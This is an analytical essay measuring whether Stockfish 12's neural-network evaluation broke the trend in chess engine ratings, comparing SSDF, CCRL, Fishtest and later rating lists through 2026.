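*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* rates Stockfish 9 at 3476 and Stockfish 11 at 3537, a rise of 61 points in just under two years. At that rate, 31 points a year, the expected gain by September 2020 was 19 points, and Stockfish 12 gained 18. The data are too imprecise to confirm such a close match. The margin of error on the gain is 46 points, or about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate, and that rate could itself be anything from 9 to 53 points a year.

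An older edition of the rating list allows the trend before Stockfish 12 to be measured over a longer period. In *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*, Sandin and Haworth (2020) rated Stockfish 8 at 3427 and Stockfish 11 at 3558 on the same machine. This gain of 41 points a year would put Stockfish 12 about two months behind the trend.

The break is harder to measure on CCRL's blitz list, because Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team gave the step of about 110 points in his October 2020 comparison but not the ratings of the earlier versions. Fast games have fewer draws, so Stockfish had probably gained at least as much each year on the blitz list as on the 40/15 list. The break would be 2.3 years at the 40/15 list's rate of 38 points a year, and 1.2 years at 60 points a year. It would reach ten years only if the blitz list had been rising by about 10 points a year, roughly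 a quarter of the 40/15 rate.

For Fishtest, the long-run rate comes from the 150 Elo points that Stockfish claimed for version 11 over version 8. That gain took 3.2 years, or about 47 points a year. At that rate, Stockfish 12's 130-point gain would have taken 2.8 years. It came about 0.6 years after Stockfish 11, so the break from the trend was 2.2 years.

| Record | Earlier rate per year | Versions used for the rate | Gain of Stockfish 12 | Break in years |
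|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL 40/15, four threads | 38 | 5 to 11 | 35 | 0.3 |
| SSDF | 31 | 9 to 11 | 18 | about 0 |
| CCRL blitz | 38 or more, assumed | — | about 110 | 2.3 or less |
| Fishtest, whole release | 47 | 8 to 11 | about 130 | 2.2 |

CCRL 40/15 and Fishtest give different results even when each is measured against its own rate, so compressed ratings on one list don't fully explain the difference. CCRL's four-thread list had shown 69% of the 150-point gain that the developers reported between versions 8 and 11. If it had shown the same share of the 130 points they reported for version 12, the gain would have been 89 points and the break about 1.7 years. The disagreement about the trend therefore depends on the earlier question of why the slower lists recorded so little of this particular gain.

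### Would the old evaluation have needed three years?

People who followed the tests in the summer of 2020 thought they were seeing a much larger advance. On 28 July volunteers produced a new network for the unofficial version of Stockfish, and Pohl, in *SPCC*, reported a 7,000-game test of it against seven engines. The new version rated 94 points above Stockfish 11 and 61 above the latest official development version, dated 17 July. One participant in the discussion thread called it a real step change and wrote that, even if the network stopped improving in mid-August, Stockfish's ordinary development would probably need about three years to catch up.

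Pohl's own figures suggest that closing the gap would take less than three years. If the network version led Stockfish 11 by 94 points and the July version by 61, the hand-written evaluation and its search had gained 33 points in the half year since January. At that pace, about 67 points a year, closing the 61-point gap would take 11 months. The gap would last three years only if the developers slowed to 20 points a year.

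The participant was allowing for a few more weeks of improvement, and by the merge in August the network had improved to a lead of 93 points over the hand-written evaluation on Fishtest. A gain of that size would have taken 1.4 years at the pace of early 2020, or two years at the 47 points a year of the preceding releases. Dividing 93 by the 32 points a year that CCRL recorded after Stockfish 8 does give about three years, but Fishtest and CCRL points are on different scales.

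Pohl instead compared the gain with the usual gap between releases. The developers usually released a version when it was about 50 points stronger than the last one, so the network version was already playing at nearly the level of a future Stockfish 13. Versions 9, 10 and 11 had come out slightly less than a year apart on average. At that pace, the network version had made two years of progress in the half-year since Stockfish 11, which put it about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

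### Other starting points and other lines

Stockfish 5 is an arbitrary starting point, so the next table repeats the calculation from other versions, again using CCRL's four-thread list. Stockfish 3 dates from late April or early May 2013, according to Hair's series, which includes monthly builds.

| Trend starts with | Date | Points gained by Stockfish 11 | Rate per year | Break in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
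| Stockfish 3 | spring 2013 | 315 | 47 | 0.1 |
| Stockfish 5 | May 2014 | 212 | 38 | 0.3 |
| Stockfish 7 | January 2016 | 155 | 38 | 0.3 |
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | 103 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Stockfish 9 | February 2018 | 50 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Stockfish 10 | November 2018 | 17 | 15 | 1.7 |

The break grows as the starting point moves later, because Stockfish's progress on this list was slowing. The last row deserves little weight, since its 17 points have a margin of error of 25. Still, someone who believes Stockfish was running out of improvements by 2019 can reasonably use one of the lower rates and conclude that the network arrived just in time to keep ratings on the list rising.

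A quadratic curve fitted to versions 5 to 11 allows for that slowdown and predicts a rating of 3505 for September 2020. Stockfish 12 is 11 points above that, equal to 0.4 years of progress at the curve's final slope. The best-fitting straight line through the same seven versions predicts 3524, 8 points above Stockfish 12's actual rating. Stockfish 11 had fallen below that line, so part of Stockfish 12's gain only brought the rating back toward it.

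Using the best rating so far, as AI Impacts does, also makes the jump smaller. CCRL's November edition rates a development build of 9 October 2019 at 3493, 12 points above Stockfish 11. That difference is within the margin of error, but taking the ratings as given, Stockfish 12 improved on the record by only 23 points in almost 11 months, when the trend predicted 38.

The answer depends more on whether the record follows Stockfish alone or the best engine of any kind. AI Impacts' SSDF series follows the best engine, and two more years of data extend it to the arrival of NNUE. Stockfish 10 led at the end of 2019 with a rating of 3529, and Stockfish 12 led at the end of 2020 with 3573. The top rating had risen by an average of 54 points a year since 1984, so the 44-point gain in 2020 was 10 points, or about two months of progress, below the trend, even though both Stockfish 11 and Stockfish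 12 came out that year. In 2018 the top rating had risen by 96 points.

If the SSDF trend starts in 2008 instead, after the Rybka jump, the rate drops to 26 points a year and 2020 shows a break of 0.7 years. The same starting point would also make 2018 a break of about four years, as large as Rybka's, because the top rating rose by 96 points that year after rising by less than 19 points a year between 2008 and 2017. Yet the only change in 2018 was that Stockfish 9 replaced Komodo 11.01 as the leader on the same type of machine.

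In fast games, Stockfish 12's jump over the previous best engine of any kind was less than half as large if Leela is included. In early September 2020, CCRL's blitz list had Stockfish 12 about 110 points above Stockfish 11 but only 50 above Leela on an RTX 2080 card, though the comparison with Leela mixes two kinds of hardware.

Fishtest's result depends heavily on the period chosen. Hair played 57 versions of Stockfish against one another, 100 games for each pair, on one thread of an old Xeon processor. On Hair's scale, Stockfish's rating rose from −494 for the build of 28 December 2012 to +8 for that of 22 December 2016, a gain of 126 points a year. At that pace, Stockfish 12 was only 0.4 years ahead. But the pace did not last. Hair's update shows a gain of just 4 points between December 2016 and April 2017, with a margin of error of about 9 points on each rating. The later rate of 47 points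 a year is the better guide to what the developers could have expected in 2020.

The rate of 80 points a year in the release note for Stockfish 14 is not a suitable baseline. It averages a gain of at least 400 points over the five years since Stockfish 7. Those years include the adoption of the network, so the baseline would already include the jump it is meant to test.

The choice of date hardly matters by comparison. Counting to the merge on 6 August instead of the release on 2 September shortens the elapsed time by 27 days, which raises every break by less than 0.1 years.

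### Joining editions and sources

All the CCRL calculations above use one edition. A long record usually has to join several editions, and the jumps in rating where they meet can be larger than the changes a reader is looking for.

SSDF rated Stockfish 11 at 3558 in July 2020 and Stockfish 12 at 3573 at the end of that year. In its May 2022 edition, it rated Stockfish 11 at 3537 and Stockfish 12 at 3555, a difference of 18 points. Comparisons across editions give different results. Stockfish 12's rating was 15 points above Stockfish 11's July 2020 rating at the end of 2020, but 3 points below it in May 2022.

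Stockfish 11's rating fell by 21 points between the two editions for two reasons. First, the whole scale moved down by about 7 points. Five entries that played no games between the editions, among them Komodo 12.3 and Deep Shredder 13, fell by 4 to 11 points, or 7 on average. The other 14 points were specific to Stockfish 11, which had entered the list with only 330 games. After 120 more, its early rating turned out to have been too high.

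Combining ratings from different editions of the SSDF list does not always distort the gap between engines. AI Impacts compared AlphaZero's rating with two top SSDF ratings from different editions, 3529 for Stockfish 10 and 3558 for Stockfish 11. These are 29 points apart, close to the 33-point gap between the two engines within the July 2020 edition.

Changes in testing method distort the rating record more. The 64-bit version of Rybka 1.1 was rated 2988 in the early CCRL snapshot in Hair's thread, but 2892 when Grace looked in 2013. The unchanged program's rating had fallen by 96 points, nearly three times what Stockfish 12 gained on CCRL's four-thread list. On CEGT's 40/4 list, the ratings of all the top engines dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012. Grace inferred that the testers had adjusted their methods, because the engines of 2011 were all still available. The same reasoning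 applies to SSDF, where the top rating fell from 3238 to 3216 between 2008 and 2011.

Adding up gains from separate tests is no safer. Hair's series puts Stockfish 8 at 445 points above Stockfish 3. The developers then claimed 150 points for version 11 over version 8, about 130 for version 12 and at least 35 for version 13. These gains add up to 760 points, but *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives 631 for the developers' own measurement from version 3 to version 13. The sum is too large by 129 points, which is about the gain claimed for Stockfish 12.

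Readers are most likely to see the long-run record in a chart on Our World in Data. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) combines data from Chess.com and SSDF. Two sets of ratings share a scale only if someone has linked them through common opponents, so a jump where the chart switches sources might not reflect progress. The SSDF data also reflect changes in the hardware used for that list. The chart is good enough to show that programs gained well over a thousand points in a few decades, but not to settle a question about 35 or even 100 points in 2020.

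### The case for a break

The gain came more suddenly than annual figures show. In Hair's tests, Stockfish gained about 10 points in an average month during the four years from December 2012, a period of unusually fast progress, and 43 in the best month between two of the dated builds. Switching from the hand-written evaluation to the network in August 2020 added 93 points. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a sharp rise after the merge in the developers' chart of progress since Stockfish 11.

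The cause is also unusually clear, because the 93 points in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* measure only the change of evaluation, with a margin of about 2 points. That gain equals two years of progress at the earlier rate of 47 points a year, with no elapsed time to subtract because both sides ran the same version of the program. Two years is small by AI Impacts' standards, but noise or a badly chosen opponent cannot easily explain the gain.

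New hardware didn't contribute to the gain either, since Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 ran on the same type of processor on SSDF's list. By contrast, Grace had to subtract 120 points for hardware from SSDF's 2008 jump before assessing Rybka. The long-run SSDF trend includes every change of machine since 1984. The latest, from the Q6600 to the eight-core Ryzen, added an average of about 39 points for the ten programs that appear on both machines in the July 2020 edition. If half of the long-run 54 points a year came from hardware, as Grace's estimate suggests, the 44 points gained in 2020 were 0.6 years ahead of the trend from programming alone.

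Participants in Hair's thread had already argued in early 2017 about what counts as a leap. Kai Laskos thought that only the rise from Rybka 1 to Rybka 3 matched Stockfish's pace since 2013. Another participant replied that Rybka had advanced in two revolutions, each leaving its rivals about a hundred points or more behind, whereas Stockfish's progress was "cumulative evolution". By that standard, the network could reasonably be called Stockfish's first revolution, at least in fast games.

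The ten-year threshold could not have detected a departure by Stockfish 12. On CCRL's four-thread list, a ten-year break required a gain of about 400 points in seven and a half months. Stockfish 12 would have needed a rating of about 3880, against opponents who averaged 3347. By the ordinary Elo formula, it would have had to score nearly 96%, or win 91% of its games and draw the rest. It lost only two of the 512 games that Banks counted, but it drew almost half of them, which left it hundreds of points short.

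## Did progress speed up after 2020?

In short games, Stockfish gained rating points about twice as fast in the year and a half after version 12 as it had before that version. After that, it gained them more slowly than it had before version 12. In long games, the ratings show no speed-up. Other engines adopted neural networks over the following years, and the engines behind the leader gained more rating points than the leader did.

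The test for a sudden jump can miss part of a new method's effect. If the method also makes further improvements easier to find, ratings climb faster for some time after it arrives. That faster climb would appear in the releases after Stockfish 12.

### From version 12 to version 19

The release dates for versions 13 to 18 come from Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines at three time controls on one type of processor. The date for version 19 is that of the release commit in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The gains are the developers' own claims.

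| Version | Released | Claimed gain (Elo) | Changes to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 19 February 2021 | at least 35 over 12 | Network retrained on billions of positions |
| 14 | 2 July 2021 | none given | Leela's training data, larger network |
| 15 | 18 April 2022 | 36 over 14 | Fourth network design |
| 16 | 30 June 2023 | up to 50 over 15 | — |
| 16.1 | 24 February 2024 | up to 27 over 16 | Eighth design, hand-written evaluation removed |
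| 17 | 6 September 2024 | up to 46 over 16 | — |
| 17.1 | 30 March 2025 | up to 20 over 17 | — |
| 18 | 31 January 2026 | up to 46 over 17 | Tenth design, with inputs for threats |
| 19 | 5 September 2026 | up to 44 over 18 | Sixteenth design, with inputs for pairs of pawns |

Leela contributed to the rise in the top rating mainly through the training data it provided for Stockfish, and little through its own games. Before version 14, Stockfish's network was trained on evaluations from Stockfish's own searches. For version 14, according to Stockfish's release note, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish with billions that the Leela project supplied with Leela's evaluations. Leela's network is far too large for an alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor, but it could score the training positions in advance, and Stockfish's small network was trained to reproduce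 those scores. By version 18, the training data included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them.

Version 14 also brought a larger network that could specialise in different phases of the game and handled large differences in material better. A new training program that ran on graphics cards could produce a good network in a couple of hours, so developers could try many more designs than when each network took days or weeks.

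The 2020 network received only the positions of the pieces and had to compute from them which pieces were under attack. The threat inputs in version 18 supply that information directly. Version 19 removed the redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, which probably added few rating points by itself. The hand-written evaluation had still been useful in 2020 for assessing lopsided positions quickly, but version 16.1 had a second, smaller network for that. The developers removed the small network too in version 19, because it had performed poorly in some positions.

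The release notes give one total rating gain for each version and do not divide it between the network and the search. Version 13 combined a retrained network with faster network code and what Stockfish's developers called significantly improved search heuristics. In the version 14 note, the developers credit mainly the network and mention only some refinements to the search. For version 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, according to its release note. The total gain was 36 points, an average of less than a fifth of a point for each change kept.

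Some of the later changes can't be clearly classed as either search or evaluation. Version 18, for example, uses correction history. When the search shows that the network's score for a position was wrong, the engine stores the error and uses it to adjust the network's scores for similar positions. Stockfish's note lists this under search, but it works by correcting the evaluation. In August 2020, the effect of the evaluation could be isolated by comparing two copies of one program that differed only in their evaluation. There is no equivalent comparison for the total gain of any later version.

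### Points a year

The Computer Chess Index edition of 7 March 2026 and CCRL's 40/15 list of 21 May 2022 each rate Stockfish versions from before and after the change. Banks posted the 40/15 list with separate ratings for one and four threads. CCRL's blitz list of May 2026 shows only the best version of each engine, so it cannot be used to measure how fast Stockfish's rating rose.

| Version | Index, 8 s + 0.08 s | Index, 60 s + 0.6 s | Index, 144 s + 1.12 s | CCRL 40/15, 1 thread | CCRL 40/15, 4 threads |
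|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 | 3299 | 3373 |
| 9 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 | 3363 | 3426 |
| 10 | 3129 | 3322 | 3393 | 3383 | 3457 |
| 11 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 | 3430 | 3473 |
| 12 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 | 3472 | 3510 |
| 13 | 3363 | 3534 | 3540 | 3500 | 3537 |
| 14 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 | 3497 | 3539 |
| 15 | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 | 3528 | 3540 |
| 16 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 | — | — |
| 17 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 | — | — |
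| 18 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 | — | — |

Only comparisons within a column are valid. The next table shows the average gain per year, excluding the step from version 11 to version 12, which would otherwise count toward the later average.

| Record | Versions 8 to 11 | Versions 12 to 15 | Versions 15 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, 8 s + 0.08 s | 39 | 83 | 24 |
| Index, 60 s + 0.6 s | 32 | 72 | 6 |
| Index, 144 s + 1.12 s | 41 | 42 | 17 |
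| CCRL 40/15, one thread | 41 | 34 | — |
| CCRL 40/15, four threads | 31 | 18 | — |

In the two faster columns of the index, Stockfish's rate of improvement doubled for 19 months and then fell below its old level. In the slowest column, the rate did not change until version 15. On CCRL's list, the later rates are lower than the earlier ones with both one thread and four, but neither drop is large enough to rule out chance. The margins of error are about 6 and 13 points a year for the one-thread rates, and 7 and 16 for the four-thread rates.

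The index gives no margins of error, and some of its ratings must be off by ten points or more. At 60 seconds, the newer version 15.1 is rated 9 points below version 15. The gain of only 6 points a year since version 15 therefore probably exaggerates the slowdown.

In the fastest games, at 8 seconds, Stockfish 12 was 3.7 years ahead of the trend from versions 8 to 11, and version 15 was 5.5 years ahead. The lead then shrank to 4.0 years by version 18 because Stockfish was improving more slowly than the old trend. In the slowest games, at 144 seconds, Stockfish went from 1.6 years ahead with version 12 to half a year behind with version 18. Measuring only the lead at version 12 would therefore miss about a third of the largest lead in the fastest games and almost none of it in the slowest.

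The developers' claims show no lasting speed-up either. They add up to 222 points in the 5.2 years from version 14 to version 19, or 43 a year, compared with 47 a year between versions 8 and 11. Most of the recent figures are also given as "up to", so they are the best results from several kinds of test. In NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a build from four days before version 19 led Stockfish 15 by 131 points over 500 games, with a margin of error of 13. That is 30 points a year since April 2022, and the total is lower than the 186 points claimed for versions 16 to 19.

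### What the draws hide

Comparing rates of progress in rating points only works if a point represents the same amount of improvement in 2026 as in 2016, and draws make this doubtful. On CCRL's four-thread list, Stockfish gained only 3 points between version 13 and version 15. Kaufman commented in Banks's thread that the next 60 points would take about forty years at this pace, although a rate of 3 points in 14 months implies about 23 years. He thought a fairly long game between top engines was almost certain to end in a draw with normal openings and four or more processors.

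Uri Blass disagreed that the ceiling was so firm. A list rating depends on how often an engine beats weaker opponents, and Stockfish's developers were mostly improving its moves. Stockfish does not avoid safe drawing lines or set traps to beat weaker engines, and Blass guessed that an engine that did could still gain 60 points. Making Stockfish faster would not be enough to achieve that gain.

Recent tests of Stockfish 18 show how much the measured gain depends on test conditions. In games of 40 moves in 10 seconds, Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* rated version 18 at 28 points above 17.1, with 62% draws. The developers' claims imply a similar difference of about 26 points. The amateur tournament SCCT (2026) rated version 18 only 3 points above version 17, with a margin of error of 5 points on each rating, whereas the developers claimed a gain of up to 46. Version 18 drew 73%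 of its games there, and the organiser noted that the releases since version 17 had brought little improvement in games from strong openings.

NextChessMove's test avoids some of this compression through its openings. In 179 of the 250 game pairs, the new build won one game and drew the other. It won both games in only 3 pairs, tied 63 and lost 5. This pattern fits the kind of openings Kaufman recommended, which leave White close to winning. But such a test has a ceiling too. An engine that won one game and drew the other in every pair would score 75%, a lead of 191 points, and could score higher only by also winning games with Black.

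Thinking time is a better measure here because draws do not distort it. Stockfish's developers said that version 17 could analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings of speed in 3.2 years, or 0.8 a year. Hippke found five doublings between version 3 in 2013 and version 13 in 2021, or about 0.64 a year, over a period that included the adoption of NNUE.

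By this measure, progress may have sped up after all. The evidence is thin because the sixfold figure comes from the developers, "roughly the same quality" is imprecise, and Hippke's games were very short. But version 17 was only 61 points above version 14 in the index's 60-second games. If the sixfold figure is even roughly right, that is about 24 points per doubling, compared with 73 in the developers' older test at the same time control. A rating point would then represent considerably more improvement than it used to.

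### The network spreads

Stockfish was not the only engine whose rating rose when it got a network. The table gives gains for four others.

| Engine | Last version before | Version after | List | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Komodo | Dragon | SSDF | over 100 |
| Wasp | 4.5 | 5.5 | SSDF | 106 |
| Booot | 6.5 | 7 | SSDF | 42 |
| Shredder | 13 | 14 | CCRL, Fischer Random | 320 |

Dragon was the first version of Komodo with an NNUE network, and Booot's developer introduced one in version 7. Wasp already had a network in version 5.0, so its 106 points also include the improvements from 5.0 to 5.5. All the gains include the effects of other changes the programmers made at the same time.

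Shredder's case is less certain. Version 13 had 3388 points in the December 2025 edition of CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and version 14 had 3708 in the September 2026 edition. Programs that did not change between the editions mostly rose by 3 to 6 points, so the scale hardly moved. The 320-point gain strongly suggests that version 14 uses a neural network, but the list records only version numbers, and the developer had years to improve the rest of the program.

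All three engines on SSDF's list gained more than the 18 points Stockfish 12 gained there, although that figure is too uncertain to show that Booot's gain of 42 was clearly larger. Still, one would expect weaker engines to gain more. Stockfish's volunteers had tuned its hand-written evaluation for years on Fishtest, and few other programmers had comparable resources, so a network had more to improve in other engines. Weaker engines also draw fewer games against the rest of the field, so an improvement can show more in their ratings.

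Leela's fall on CCRL's blitz list shows how much other engines have improved since 2020. In September 2020, Leela on an RTX 2080 card ranked second, behind Stockfish 12. In the 16 May 2026 edition, 31 engines ranked above a later version of Leela on the same card (CCRL, 2026). Most of them used eight threads, but nine used only one.

Newer engines have also overtaken older versions of Stockfish. In Schröder's test, Stockfish 18 played 3,000 games against each of nine opponents. Stockfish 15 scored 37.1% against it, while Reckless scored 45.5%, PlentyChess 43.9% and Obsidian 38.2%. Reckless and PlentyChess were clearly stronger than Stockfish 15, which had been the best version of Stockfish less than four years earlier, but Obsidian's advantage over it was small.

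### When everyone improves at once

If every engine gains the same amount of strength, their results against one another do not change. Suppose a rating list contains only engines A, B and C, and its testers fix the average at 3400. Adding a neural network makes each engine 100 points stronger. A adds one first, and B and C follow a year later.

| Stage | A | B | C | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
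| No networks | 3500 | 3400 | 3300 | 70% |
| Only A has a network | 3567 | 3367 | 3267 | 80% |
| All three have networks | 3500 | 3400 | 3300 | 70% |

A gains only 67 points in the second row because the average is fixed, and B and C each lose 33 although they play exactly as before. In the third row, all the ratings are back where they started. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would conclude that the network had helped A only briefly, even though each engine would beat its old self by 64% to 36%.

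Keeping old versions on the list can prevent this. If the testers keep the original B and fix its rating at 3400, the final ratings are 3600 for A, 3500 for the new B and 3400 for C. CCRL, CEGT and SSDF all keep old programs and their results in the calculation, so a general improvement does not disappear from their lists. But testers pair engines of similar strength, so a new engine rarely plays a program from 2018. The two are compared through a series of engines in between, and the rating program and the draws can shrink the rating gap at every step.

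Ratings fell on one of CCRL's smaller lists after its tester removed the old programs. The list covers Chess324, another variant with shuffled starting positions. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (Banks) shows Torch 4 leading with 3853, on a list that still included engines rated as low as 3431. The tester then restarted the list with a smaller group of strong engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows Stockfish 18 leading with 3829. The top rating had fallen by 24 points even though the engines had improved. Obsidian 16, an unchanged program, had lost 27 points, and Integral 7 had lost 25.

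### Did the middle of the list rise more than the top?

The median rating of the leading engines should measure general improvement better than the top rating, which depends on one program that already draws most of its games. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the top rating on the Fischer Random list rose by 11 points, from 4090 to 4101. The median of the top 20 rose by 62, from 3980 to 4042, and that of the top 50 by 169, from 3760 to 3929.

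Part of this came from a change in what the testers covered. Five of the top 20 engines in September had not been on the list in December, and Leela had moved from an ordinary processor to a graphics card, which raised its rating from 3466 to 4080. Without these six engines, the median of the top 20 still rose by 48 points. Tarnished gained 144 points between versions 4 and 6, and pawnocchio gained 113 between 1.8.1 and 2.0.1, while Stockfish gained 12 from version 17.1 to 18.

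Houdini 6 never changed, so it can serve as a fixed point for measuring progress in the years around 2020. It lost the 2018 TCEC final to Stockfish by 41 to 59, a deficit of 63 Elo points. CCRL's blitz list of May 2026 rates it at 3520 on four threads, in 86th place. Stockfish 17.1 is 272 points ahead, so Stockfish's lead over Houdini has grown by about 209 points. The median rating of the top 20 engines is 3750, which is 230 points above Houdini. Because Houdini was a finalist in 2018, the median at that time must have been below it, and has since risen by more than 230 points.

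The comparison mixes TCEC's long games with blitz, where Stockfish's lead in 2018 would probably have been larger than 63. Correcting for this would make the leader's rise even smaller. Even so, the comparison covers eight years of improvements of every kind, and the move to networks was only one of them.

A larger rise in the median would not necessarily appear as a clearer step. Stockfish changed its evaluation on a single day, but Komodo followed within months, and Wasp and Booot took longer. Many of today's leading engines, including Reckless and PlentyChess, appeared only after 2020 and entered the lists at different times. Their arrival would have spread the rise in the median over several years, even if each network brought a sudden gain to the engine that adopted it. The median on the Fischer Random list also rose by about 50 points in eight months without a change as fundamental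 as NNUE. The medians of successive editions from 2020 to 2022 could show how steep the rise was, but working out how much of it came from networks would also require the individual engines' histories.
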